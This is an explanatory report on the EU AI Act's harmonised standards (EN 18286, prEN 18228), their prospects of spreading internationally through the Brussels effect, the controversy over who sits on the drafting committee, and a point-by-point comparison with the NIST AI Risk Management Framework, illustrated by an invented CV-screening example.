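# The international influence of Europe's AI standards, and how they compare with the NIST framework

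## What Europe's AI standards are and how far they have got

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk, banning a few, strictly regulating a longer list of "high-risk" uses such as hiring, law enforcement and medical devices, and placing light duties or none on the rest. The Act sets out in general terms what the makers of high-risk systems must do. The technical detail comes from standards (agreed specifications) written by CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies.

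Companies worldwide sell AI in Europe, so Europe's AI standards could shape products and laws well beyond it. How far their influence reaches depends first on their legal status and on how many exist. As of December 2026, only one has full legal effect.

### Broad duties in the law, detail in the standards

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out the essential requirements for high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must manage the system's risks, use data of suitable quality, build in logging, inform users, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the company itself to run a quality management system, which consists of written policies and procedures for complying with the law. None of these articles gives a number or a test method, so the Act doesn't specify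 how much accuracy is appropriate or how to measure bias in a dataset.

The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, under the New Approach. Lawmakers set the essential requirements and standards bodies work out how to meet them, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The method suits goods such as toys and machinery, which raise mostly engineering questions. It fits the AI Act less well, because the Act's requirements also protect fundamental rights, and engineers alone cannot settle how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable.

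### From a request to a legal effect

Work on a standard starts when the European Commission sends the standards bodies a request naming the legal requirements it wants covered. For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (checking whether a system meets the rules).

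JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Several EU officials attend as "European Counsellors". They do not draft, but they monitor whether the texts stay in line with the AI Act. The Commission sees each draft before it goes out for comment.

A draft, which carries the prefix prEN, then goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone in a member country may also comment, even if they don't belong to a standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). To pass, a draft needs support from enough members, representing enough of the population. The committee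 works through the comments and normally puts the revised text to a second, formal vote. If that succeeds, the text becomes an EN, a finished European standard.

An EN has no special standing under the AI Act until the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission does this once it is satisfied that the text accurately reflects the law. Authorities then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the Act's provisions, so a company can see which provisions the presumption covers.

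A company that does not follow a listed standard must prove that its product meets the Act's requirements, which are too general to test directly. If the company does follow one, an authority that doubts the product must prove that it does not conform. The standards are voluntary in law, but this difference in the burden of proof gives providers of high-risk products strong reasons to use them, and small firms without a legal department perhaps the strongest. *Making digital regulation work*, an essay published in March 2025 on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the standards as the cornerstone of compliance with the Act.

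Standards bodies sell harmonised standards like any other publication, even though the European Ombudsman treats them as part of EU law and the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished ones. DIN charges from €173.40 for *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German draft of the risk management standard.

Members of CEN and CENELEC must also give each EN the status of a national standard "without any alteration", according to the draft text in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The members come from 34 countries, including seven outside the EU: Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Estonia's standards body, EVS, for example, offers the quality management standard as EVS-EN 18286, and the British and Turkish standards bodies are bound by the same rule. The standards are therefore adopted automatically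 outside the EU, but where the AI Act does not apply, a national edition gives a company guidance and no presumption of conformity.

### EN 18286, the first standard to get through

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard that has completed its enquiry, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The draft failed because too few members voted in favour and those members represented too small a share of the population, and it drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The project editor drafted responses to the comments, and the committee set aside 2 to 6 March in London to deal with the responses that members still disputed.

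This time the members approved the revised text, in a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records. The standard was published in July. On 14 October 2026 the Commission listed it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

For this standard, at least, most of the delay came from drafting rather than voting. The committee took almost two and a half years from the Commission's first request in May 2023 to get a draft ready for enquiry. Going from enquiry to listing then took just under a year, even with a failed vote.

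What does a company that follows EN 18286 have to do? The draft of October 2025 equates quality with compliance: a provider's system is good if it keeps the provider within every rule of the AI Act that applies to it. The company must

- identify the rules that apply and write a strategy for meeting them;
- assign responsibilities and make sure that staff are competent;
- control its data, its suppliers and any changes to the AI system;
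- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

One annex describes how to consult affected people about fundamental rights. Companies can add the new requirements to a quality system they already run, such as a medical device maker's system under the international standard ISO 13485. The draft also includes a table showing how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute because its goals and definitions differ from the Act's.

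The drafters tailored the text to providers in the EU and to foreign providers that already sell there or plan to, according to the draft in CEN's record.

EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its compliance work. The other standards, which are not finished, cover matters such as how to measure bias and what to log. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) is therefore generous in saying that "this standard changes everything".

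### The other drafts

All the standards that the Commission requested, except EN 18286, were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament research note on the Act's timetable. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development in July 2026 (*AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026). Of these documents, only EN 18286 is in the Official Journal.

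The most important of the open drafts is probably prEN 18228, on risk management. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and sets out how to judge whether a provider's measures reduce them to an acceptable level. CEN sent it to enquiry in May 2026 (CEN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Finland's consultation ran from 10 May to 9 July, according to its standards body, SFS (2026), while the consultation by DIN, the German standards body, ran from 11 September to 11 November. No result appears in the public record as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the draft has passed. The cybersecurity draft entered enquiry on 7 May 2026 (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026).

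| Draft | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In enquiry from May 2026 (CEN); German consultation closed on 11 November (DIN); no public result |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness: logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission for review before enquiry in February 2026 (ETUC); in development in July (Portail Qualité) |
| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness: accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission in February 2026 (ETUC); in development in July under a new title (Portail Qualité) |
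| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In enquiry from 7 May 2026 (CEN) |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due with the Commission by 15 June 2026 (ETUC); in development in July (Portail Qualité) |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Due with the Commission by 15 June 2026 (ETUC); in development in July (Portail Qualité) |

By July 2026 the Luxembourg list showed three parts in place of the two trustworthiness drafts, covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Accuracy and robustness no longer had a separate entry. The list gives only the major projects, so that material may well survive elsewhere, but part 2 now has a different subject from the one a company would have prepared for in February.

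### Missed deadlines and a later start

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards, and the Commission updated its request in June 2025. The European Parliament gives the new deadline as August 2025 and notes that the standards bodies missed it too, while slides that JTC 21 presented to the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. The committee was late on either date, since it had published only one of the standards by August 2026.

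On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee committees such as JTC 21, put on hold any new AI project outside the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October they adopted two more measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could go straight to publication without a formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026.

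When a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version of the standard, so companies will first use a version that doesn't address them. EN 18286 could not skip the vote because it had failed its enquiry, so JTC 21 answered its 1,288 comments before publication. A draft that passes narrowly might be published with a similar number of objections unresolved. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and stress that every draft still goes through its working group and a full public enquiry.

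Outsiders also have trouble following the work. A complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups, and took the matter to the Ombudsman. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that standards bodies develop AI standards more openly, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission has focused mainly on speed. In October 2026 it proposed changes that would speed up the whole European standards system and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

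Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, when providers would have had almost no standards to follow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026 also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its recitals cite the late standards as one reason, along with the late appointment of national authorities. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

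EN 18286 offers a presumption of conformity with duties that do not bind anyone until December 2027. Companies can adopt it early, and some presumably will, but no authority has yet had to apply that presumption. For now, any evidence of the standard's use, in Europe or elsewhere, comes from firms preparing for those duties.

### No standards for general-purpose models

The best-known AI products fall largely outside this work. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, including large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Harmonised standards could also give the makers of these models a presumption of conformity, but the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

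A voluntary code of practice fills the gap. The Commission has endorsed it and presents it as a practical compliance tool comparable to standards, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give.

JTC 21's standards therefore affect frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, only indirectly. If a company builds a hiring tool on such a model, the tool is a high-risk system and the standards apply to it. They do not cover how the developer trains the underlying model or tests it for dangerous capabilities. Forecasts that the world will adopt Europe's AI standards are, for now, about products such as recruitment software and medical devices.

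## Whether companies and governments outside the EU will adopt the standards

Predictions that Europe's AI rules will spread mostly rest on the Brussels effect, an idea that the legal scholar Anu Bradford set out in a 2012 article and a 2020 book of the same name. EU rules can spread de facto, when companies follow them in countries that don't require it, or de jure, when other governments write similar rules. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, spread both ways. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58% of popular websites gave US users the GDPR's rights to erase their data and to move it elsewhere, and counts six countries with similar laws, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand.

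Their study examines whether the AI Act will do the same. They wrote two years before the Act entered into force, using the Commission's 2021 proposal, so their forecast is about the law's requirements rather than the text of any standard.

### Five conditions for a Brussels effect

When the EU tightens its rules, a company that sells there has to decide whether to stay and, if so, whether to also sell the compliant product outside the EU. Bradford's conditions for a company to sell a single product worldwide are a large market, strict rules, a regulator able to write and enforce them, customers who don't go elsewhere, and a product that is hard to split into versions. Siegmann and Anderljung broaden several of these conditions and apply each to AI.

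The EU makes up at least 15% of the global AI market and multinational companies dominate the industry, so few large suppliers would stop selling there. But the high-risk category is less global than the industry as a whole. Many of its uses are governmental, such as border control and the courts, and national or regional companies do most credit scoring.

The EU's rules can change how companies operate abroad only if they are stricter than the rules there. The study predicted that EU rules would be stricter than those in the United States. Its prediction was less certain for China, which by 2022 had already regulated recommendation algorithms, in some respects more strictly than the EU.

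A capable regulator writes rules that companies can follow at a reasonable cost, ideally before other governments act, and punishes companies that break them. The study rated the EU's capability as a regulator highly.

Adoption outside the EU depends partly on demand, because compliance can raise prices or remove features. The Commission estimated that the Act would add at most 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it had ordered put the figure as high as 17%. European customers can't easily buy their AI elsewhere, but customers abroad can choose a cheaper product that ignores the EU's rules. They may still prefer a compliant product if they come to see compliance as a sign of quality.

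The last condition depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. If the EU's rules affect how a company trains its model, a second version requires a second model, with its own data, testing and upkeep. Other rules require only a late change, as when Tesla limited its Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

On this basis, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for some high-risk products, especially medical devices, which manufacturers tend to design once for the whole world. They said only that it would "plausibly" occur for hiring software, and thought it unlikely for credit scoring and most government systems.

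They also expected some de jure spread, and described four ways it could happen:

- a government copies the EU's rules because it expects them to work;
- the EU promotes its rules in international bodies;
- companies that already comply lobby their own governments to bind their competitors too;
- the EU makes trade depend on similar rules.

The study found that the lobbying route had been demonstrated for only one EU scheme, on environmental management, and judged the trade route implausible for AI. According to the study, copying is most likely in smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU, possible in China, and much less likely at the federal level in the United States.

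### Copying the law without the standards

Even if that forecast is right, governments that copy the Act may not adopt the European standards. A government can copy the Act's list of high-risk uses and then point companies to international standards, its own standards, or none. Harmonised standards are voluntary even inside the EU, so a US company could meet the Act's requirements in every country it sells to without using them.

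EN 18286 would be especially hard to adopt outside the EU. Its October 2025 draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, so a country with a different law would have to rewrite much of it. The unfinished drafts on bias, datasets and cybersecurity are more technical and would probably be easier to reuse.

Adopting EU rules can also change very little. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that more than a dozen countries took up the approach of the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, but doubted that this had much practical effect, because the directive had not led to much litigation even in the EU.

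### One version or two: an invented example

Suppose a US company makes software that screens CVs. It has decided to stay in the EU, so it will pay for a compliant version in any case. It now has to choose what to sell to its 1,000 customers outside the EU. The figures in this example are invented.

Keeping two versions costs the company $2 million a year, of which $1.5 million pays engineers for the second version and $0.5 million pays for separate testing and documentation. Applying the European standard everywhere costs $1.5 million. The company spends $1 million on extra logging and support for human review, at $1,000 per non-EU customer, and loses $0.5 million in profit from customers who switch to a cheaper rival. It therefore sells the European version everywhere.

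| Case (invented annual costs) | Two versions | European version everywhere | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $2.0m | $1.5m | One version |
| Engineering for the second version falls to $0.6m | $1.1m | $1.5m | Two versions |
| Twice as many customers outside the EU | $2.0m | $3.0m | Two versions |

Making a second version becomes the better choice if the engineering cost falls below $1 million, which could happen if the European features were settings that the company can switch off. It also becomes the better choice if the company has many more customers abroad, because the cost of a single version grows with every customer while the cost of a second version hardly changes. Customers' preferences can outweigh both factors. If buyers outside the EU valued European compliance enough to turn the $0.5 million loss into a $0.5 million gain, the single version would cost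 a net $0.5 million in the first two cases and be the better choice in both.

Whether companies will sell one version of real hiring software worldwide depends largely on drafts that JTC 21 has not finished. A company can probably add human oversight late in development and at little cost, but requirements on training data are harder to meet. The 2021 proposal required training data to take account of the place where a system will be used. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that a strict reading, under which systems for Europe must be trained only on European data, would push companies to make separate products. If the standards on datasets and bias are demanding on this point, they could therefore make a worldwide version less likely.

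Quality management works differently, because it governs how a company's staff work. The same study gives the example of a company with one quality system, which must either upgrade it for everyone or run two. Few managers would want two sets of procedures for the same engineers, so parts of EN 18286 could spread inside a company that still sells two products. The company might well keep the parts it finds useful, such as control of suppliers, and drop those that only serve the AI Act. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell that the company was using the standard.

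### The sceptics' case and the evidence since 2025

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published "The EU AI Act Will Have Global Impact, but a Limited Brussels Effect" in June 2022. His view is closer to the forecast above than the title suggests. Siegmann and Anderljung report that he, too, expects a single worldwide version where one algorithm serves an international platform, as with LinkedIn's recommendations of job candidates. He thinks this is less likely where companies already sell different products in different regions. He thinks it more likely than Siegmann and Anderljung do that companies will tell users everywhere when they are dealing with a chatbot.

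So the disagreement is mostly about how many high-risk products resemble LinkedIn. Events since then have given the sceptics a better argument, about the EU's capacity as a regulator. The 2022 forecast relied partly on the EU acting first and writing workable rules. Instead, the standards came late and the EU postponed the rules for hiring software to December 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 and the Council adopted it only on 29 June 2026, so companies that had to choose a product design in early 2026 had no firm date to plan for and good reason to wait.

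The delay weakens the case for a de facto effect but doesn't refute it, because the EU market is no smaller and a second version is no cheaper to make. It probably weakens the de jure case more, because governments that want AI rules now may not wait for Europe to try out its own.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and a bill approved by Brazil's Senate both resemble the EU's approach. The South Korean act, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, and the Brazilian bill also sorts AI systems by risk. But Siegmann and Anderljung caution that it is difficult to tell whether a government borrowed from the EU or responded to the same problem. These texts are not evidence that the standards are spreading, because legislators in both countries voted in December 2024, 19 months before the first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act was published.

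A foreign law or public tender that cited EN 18286 would be much stronger evidence. Lawmakers and procurement officials have had only five months to write one, and the other harmonised standards are not yet available to cite. For now, a lack of citations would be weak evidence about the standards' prospects.

### How non-EU companies take part in JTC 21

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that companies outside the EU would want a larger part in making its rules if those rules were going to affect them anyway. Taking part is fairly easy because JTC 21's experts join through national standards bodies. For example, a US or Chinese company with a subsidiary in Germany can have an employee there join the German body's work on AI. If that body then appoints the employee to JTC 21, he or she helps write the drafts with the other experts.

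The company gets early access to texts that CEN and CENELEC do not circulate outside the bodies involved. Its expert can argue for requirements that match what the company already does, which would lower the cost of complying in Europe and of offering a single version worldwide. Companies have less control over the final decision, which the national bodies and the Commission make.

This influence could help the standards spread while reducing their effect on what companies do. If US companies succeed in bringing the texts close to their existing practice, they can apply the standards everywhere at little cost because they will have little to change.

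### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, published a count of the committee's members. Of the 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Almost a quarter of these worked for US companies, which is at most about 19 people, or one in seven of all members. That is a strong presence for one foreign country but far from a majority.

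The committee's own survey seems to contradict the campaigners. JTC 21 sent its members a questionnaire in March 2025, and according to the European Commission, it showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Of the 195 eligible participants, 146 responded, and ETUC notes that nobody can guarantee the responses are representative.

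Both counts may be right. The gap is probably due to consultants, since a self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire, while the campaigners counted consultancies as industry. Without the 24 consultants, companies made up only 38% of the campaigners' list. The survey's majority would disappear if most of the 49 people who did not respond worked for companies.

Headcounts also don't measure how much work each member can do. Mélanie Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts for her doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). She found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to take part. A team can follow several drafts at once and attend meetings that a lone academic has to miss. Gornet concludes that large multinationals are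 over-represented in Europe's standards bodies and have significant influence there.

According to Gornet's thesis, the standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. Gornet warns that the main trustworthiness standard could largely repeat existing legal and ethical requirements. Such a text would be easy to adopt abroad but would give developers little guidance.

The European Commission rejects the charge that industry has captured the committee. It argues that the work needs industry's technical expertise and that companies, as the main users of the standards, have a reasonable claim to help write them. It also points to the groups it funds to represent other interests. It gives ANEC, the consumer body, an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, for work on all standards, not only those on AI. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms,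 leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the risk management draft. This counts against the idea that large companies control the whole process, though a group's leader does not necessarily write its text.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because the membership list on the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The group wanted the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. It also wanted the Commission to make consultants disclose their clients and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups.

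The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defends the process and calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that its own expert groups bar members with conflicts of interest, but that the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude anyone whose employer sells AI. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The two bodies added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about this work, including publishing a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

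The Ombudswoman was not fully satisfied. In April 2026 she wrote to the Commission that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and properly reviews the substance of their work. But she suggested several ways for the Commission to press them to be more open, and published these suggestions on 27 November.

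The decision clears the Commission's conduct but doesn't show who has the most influence over the drafts. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, but the Commission could act on them through its October 2026 proposal on the standards system, which would replace the 2012 regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

### ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286

Companies outside the EU have had much longer to adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, than EN 18286. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic both had ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by January 2025, nine months before EN 18286 went to enquiry. A certificate is useful in any country where customers recognise it, regardless of local law.

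ISO/IEC 42001 does not replace EN 18286 in Europe, because the European Commission did not accept it as a substitute. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still has to show by other means that its quality management meets the AI Act.

CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry until 12 February 2026 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, although they do not intend it to be harmonised under the Act, according to ETUC. If they adopt it, two standards on the management of AI will have "EN" in their names but only one will give a presumption of conformity, which may confuse buyers.

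The presumption of conformity gives a US company that sells hiring software in Europe a good reason to add EN 18286 before December 2027. A company that sells no high-risk AI systems in Europe gets no legal benefit from EN 18286, and its customers are more likely to have heard of the ISO certificate.

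## How the European standards compare with the NIST framework

A company that only wants guidance on managing AI risk has a free American alternative to the European standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, almost three years before the first European draft went to enquiry. The framework is voluntary, and companies can use it for any kind of AI in any sector.

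### How the NIST framework works

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it after a request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*. The framework is meant for every organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whereas JTC 21 writes its standards mainly for providers.

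The framework divides the work into four functions:

- Govern covers the organisation itself, including its policies, responsibilities, training and control of suppliers.
- Map covers the context of one AI system, such as its purpose, its users and the people it could harm.
- Measure covers testing and tracking the risks found under Map.
- Manage covers deciding which risks to treat, treating them, and watching the system after release.

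These functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome and leaves the method to the organisation. For example, one subcategory under Measure is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. It does not specify a test or pass mark. A companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve each outcome, but NIST does not intend the framework as a checklist.

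In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, from false answers stated confidently to help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions, each linked to a subcategory of the framework. The profile gives developers guidance on large language models, for which the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards.

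### A framework under revision

In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026, and no new version appears to have followed. Meanwhile, it has kept extending the existing version. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

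NIST could delete a little or a lot. It would have to rewrite or drop one of the Govern categories, which is about workforce diversity and inclusion. The subcategory on fairness and bias is elsewhere in the framework, and the plan does not order NIST to remove it. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that companies that rely on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want to protect against the risks NIST deletes.

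A different part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests advanced models. In March, NIST (2026) presented the centre's focus areas, which include tracking competition with China and shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt US AI. The centre later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes this change in wording at NASA.

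CAISSI is poorly placed to lead an international effort. It has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research on models, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still produces guidance, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about evaluating "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people can do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

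The NIST project closest to JTC 21's work is called "zero drafts". NIST picks a topic, collects comments, writes a thorough draft standard and then offers it to a standards body, which can change it before adopting it. The aim is to speed up formal standard-setting and to bring in people who don't normally take part. The pilot has two topics:

- documentation of models and datasets for the public, on which NIST released a first full draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September;
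- testing and evaluation, which so far has only an outline.

NIST chose topics that overlap little with existing standards projects, and the testing draft will not prescribe particular methods. Neither text is a standard yet, but if a standards body takes one up, American ideas would enter a formal standard when the text is easiest to change.

### Point by point

The European texts in this comparison are EN 18286, on quality management, and prEN 18228, on risk management. The opening pages of prEN 18228 are public in the Slovenian edition. They contain the scope, the full table of contents and many of the definitions, but show only the headings of the requirements.

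| | NIST AI RMF | EN 18286 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary; some US state laws reward its use | Voluntary; gives a presumption of conformity | None while a draft |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The organisation | Not its main subject; the goal is compliance with the AI Act | The provider, using objective criteria |
| Whose harm counts | People, organisations, society and the environment | Those whom the AI Act protects | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
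| Auditable requirements | No, only outcomes to aim for | Yes | Yes, if the final text keeps them |
| Who writes it | NIST, after public comment | JTC 21; national bodies vote | JTC 21; national bodies vote |
| Time taken | About two years from the Act of Congress | Almost three and a half years from request to listing | Unfinished after three and a half years |
| Price | Free | Sold by national bodies | €173.40 or more for the German draft |

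The NIST framework and JTC 21's draft risk standard, prEN 18228, are closer on acceptable risk than their legal settings suggest. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. The European draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". For example, it sets no maximum error rate for hiring software.

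prEN 18228 and the NIST framework differ in what a company must do before it accepts a risk. Under prEN 18228, management needs a policy for setting the criteria for accepting risks, and the company needs a process for updating them. The company then judges each remaining risk against the criteria, then all the remaining risks together. An auditor can ask for records of each step. A company that uses the NIST framework may keep equally good records, but it can also adopt only a few subcategories and still truthfully say that it uses the framework.

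The NIST framework defines harm more broadly, including damage to a company's own business and reputation, and to the planet. JTC 21 took its approach from product safety, and prEN 18228 explicitly excludes risks to the organisation itself. Under the draft, damage to property or the environment counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The NIST framework is therefore more useful to a manager who wants one register for every risk that AI poses to the business. A rejected job applicant has more to gain from the European draft, because it does not let the company weigh the applicant's rights against its own profits.

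prEN 18228 states that organisations can use it regardless of location. But many of its definitions come from the AI Act, and "placing on the market" means the EU market. prEN 18228 also requires organisations to follow parts of prEN 18229-1, the unfinished draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, so a company cannot fully apply prEN 18228 until it has that draft too.

NIST's speed advantage is smaller than the table suggests. NIST can change its text without a vote by 34 countries, and it produced the generative AI profile about nine months after President Biden ordered it. But the revision that the Trump administration ordered in July 2025 has taken longer, although it mainly involves deletions. Because NIST is part of the executive branch, a new president can also order changes to the content. No single government can order changes to a European standard, although the Commission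 can refuse to list one.

### One hiring tool, two files

The hypothetical US company from earlier built its CV-screening software using the NIST framework and now has to prepare for the EU duties that take effect in December 2027.

Under Govern, the company made one manager responsible for the product and wrote rules for choosing suppliers. Under Map, it recorded that the software ranks applicants for human recruiters and could treat women unfairly. Under Measure, it ran the software on 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women with similar qualifications. The software shortlisted 400 men and 340 women, so women were selected at 85% of the men's rate. Since 1978, US agencies have treated a rate below 80% as a rule-of-thumb sign of possible discrimination in hiring. Under Manage, the company accepted the gap because the result was above that threshold, and it scheduled a new test every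 quarter.

The company can reuse the test results in its European file, but it has to revisit its decision to accept the gap. It now needs a criterion that it can justify on fundamental-rights grounds in Europe, where equality law sets no fixed ratio. If it chose 0.9, the software would have to shortlist at least 360 women for the 400 men on the shortlist. The software falls 20 short, so the company would have to address a gap that it had accepted in the American file.

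The company then has to reduce the risk. Article 9 of the AI Act puts design changes ahead of other controls and of instructions to users, so a warning to recruiters would not be enough if retraining the model could feasibly fix the problem. The contents list of prEN 18228 also includes a hierarchy of controls. After applying it, the company verifies the controls, evaluates the remaining risks, checks that the controls are complete, and judges the overall remaining risk.

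| Part of the European file | What the company can reuse from its NIST work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and misuse | Description of the software and its users | Foreseeable misuse, such as rejecting everyone below a score unread |
| Acceptable risk | Record of the earlier decision | Objective criteria and the reasons for them |
| Bias testing | Data, method and results | A test plan tied to the criteria; tests for other groups |
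| Human oversight | Notes on how recruiters use the rankings | Evidence against prEN 18229-1, once finished |
| Quality management | Responsibilities, training, supplier rules | A strategy for meeting each duty in the AI Act |
| After sale | Quarterly tests | Procedures for reporting serious incidents to EU authorities |

Some tasks have no counterpart in the NIST framework. The company must draw up an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, register the system in an EU database and appoint a representative in the EU. For hiring software, it can do the conformity assessment itself. Clear standards are more valuable in that case because nobody else checks the file before sale.

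A company that has already done the NIST work can reuse much of its testing and description for the European standards, but it still has to make most of the decisions they require. The reverse is easier, because a company that completes the European file for a product first has already produced most of what the NIST framework recommends for it. It would mainly have to cover risks to its own business and to the environment.

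### What the crosswalks show

Companies that want to reuse work they did for one framework when adopting another often start with a crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of the two frameworks. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen. In August 2025, INCITS/AI, the committee through which the United States takes part in ISO/IEC SC 42, supplied the crosswalks for ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing an AI system's impact. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001.

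None of the listed crosswalks covers a JTC 21 standard. The closest is a NIST table from January 2023 that relates the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI to several policy documents, including the proposed AI Act, which lawmakers changed considerably before adopting it. The table compares broad principles such as safety and fairness.

One of NIST's listing rules may hinder a European entry. It requires the document compared with the framework in the table to be free online, and EN 18286 is not. NIST evidently does not apply the rule strictly, since it lists ISO and IEC standards, which are also sold.

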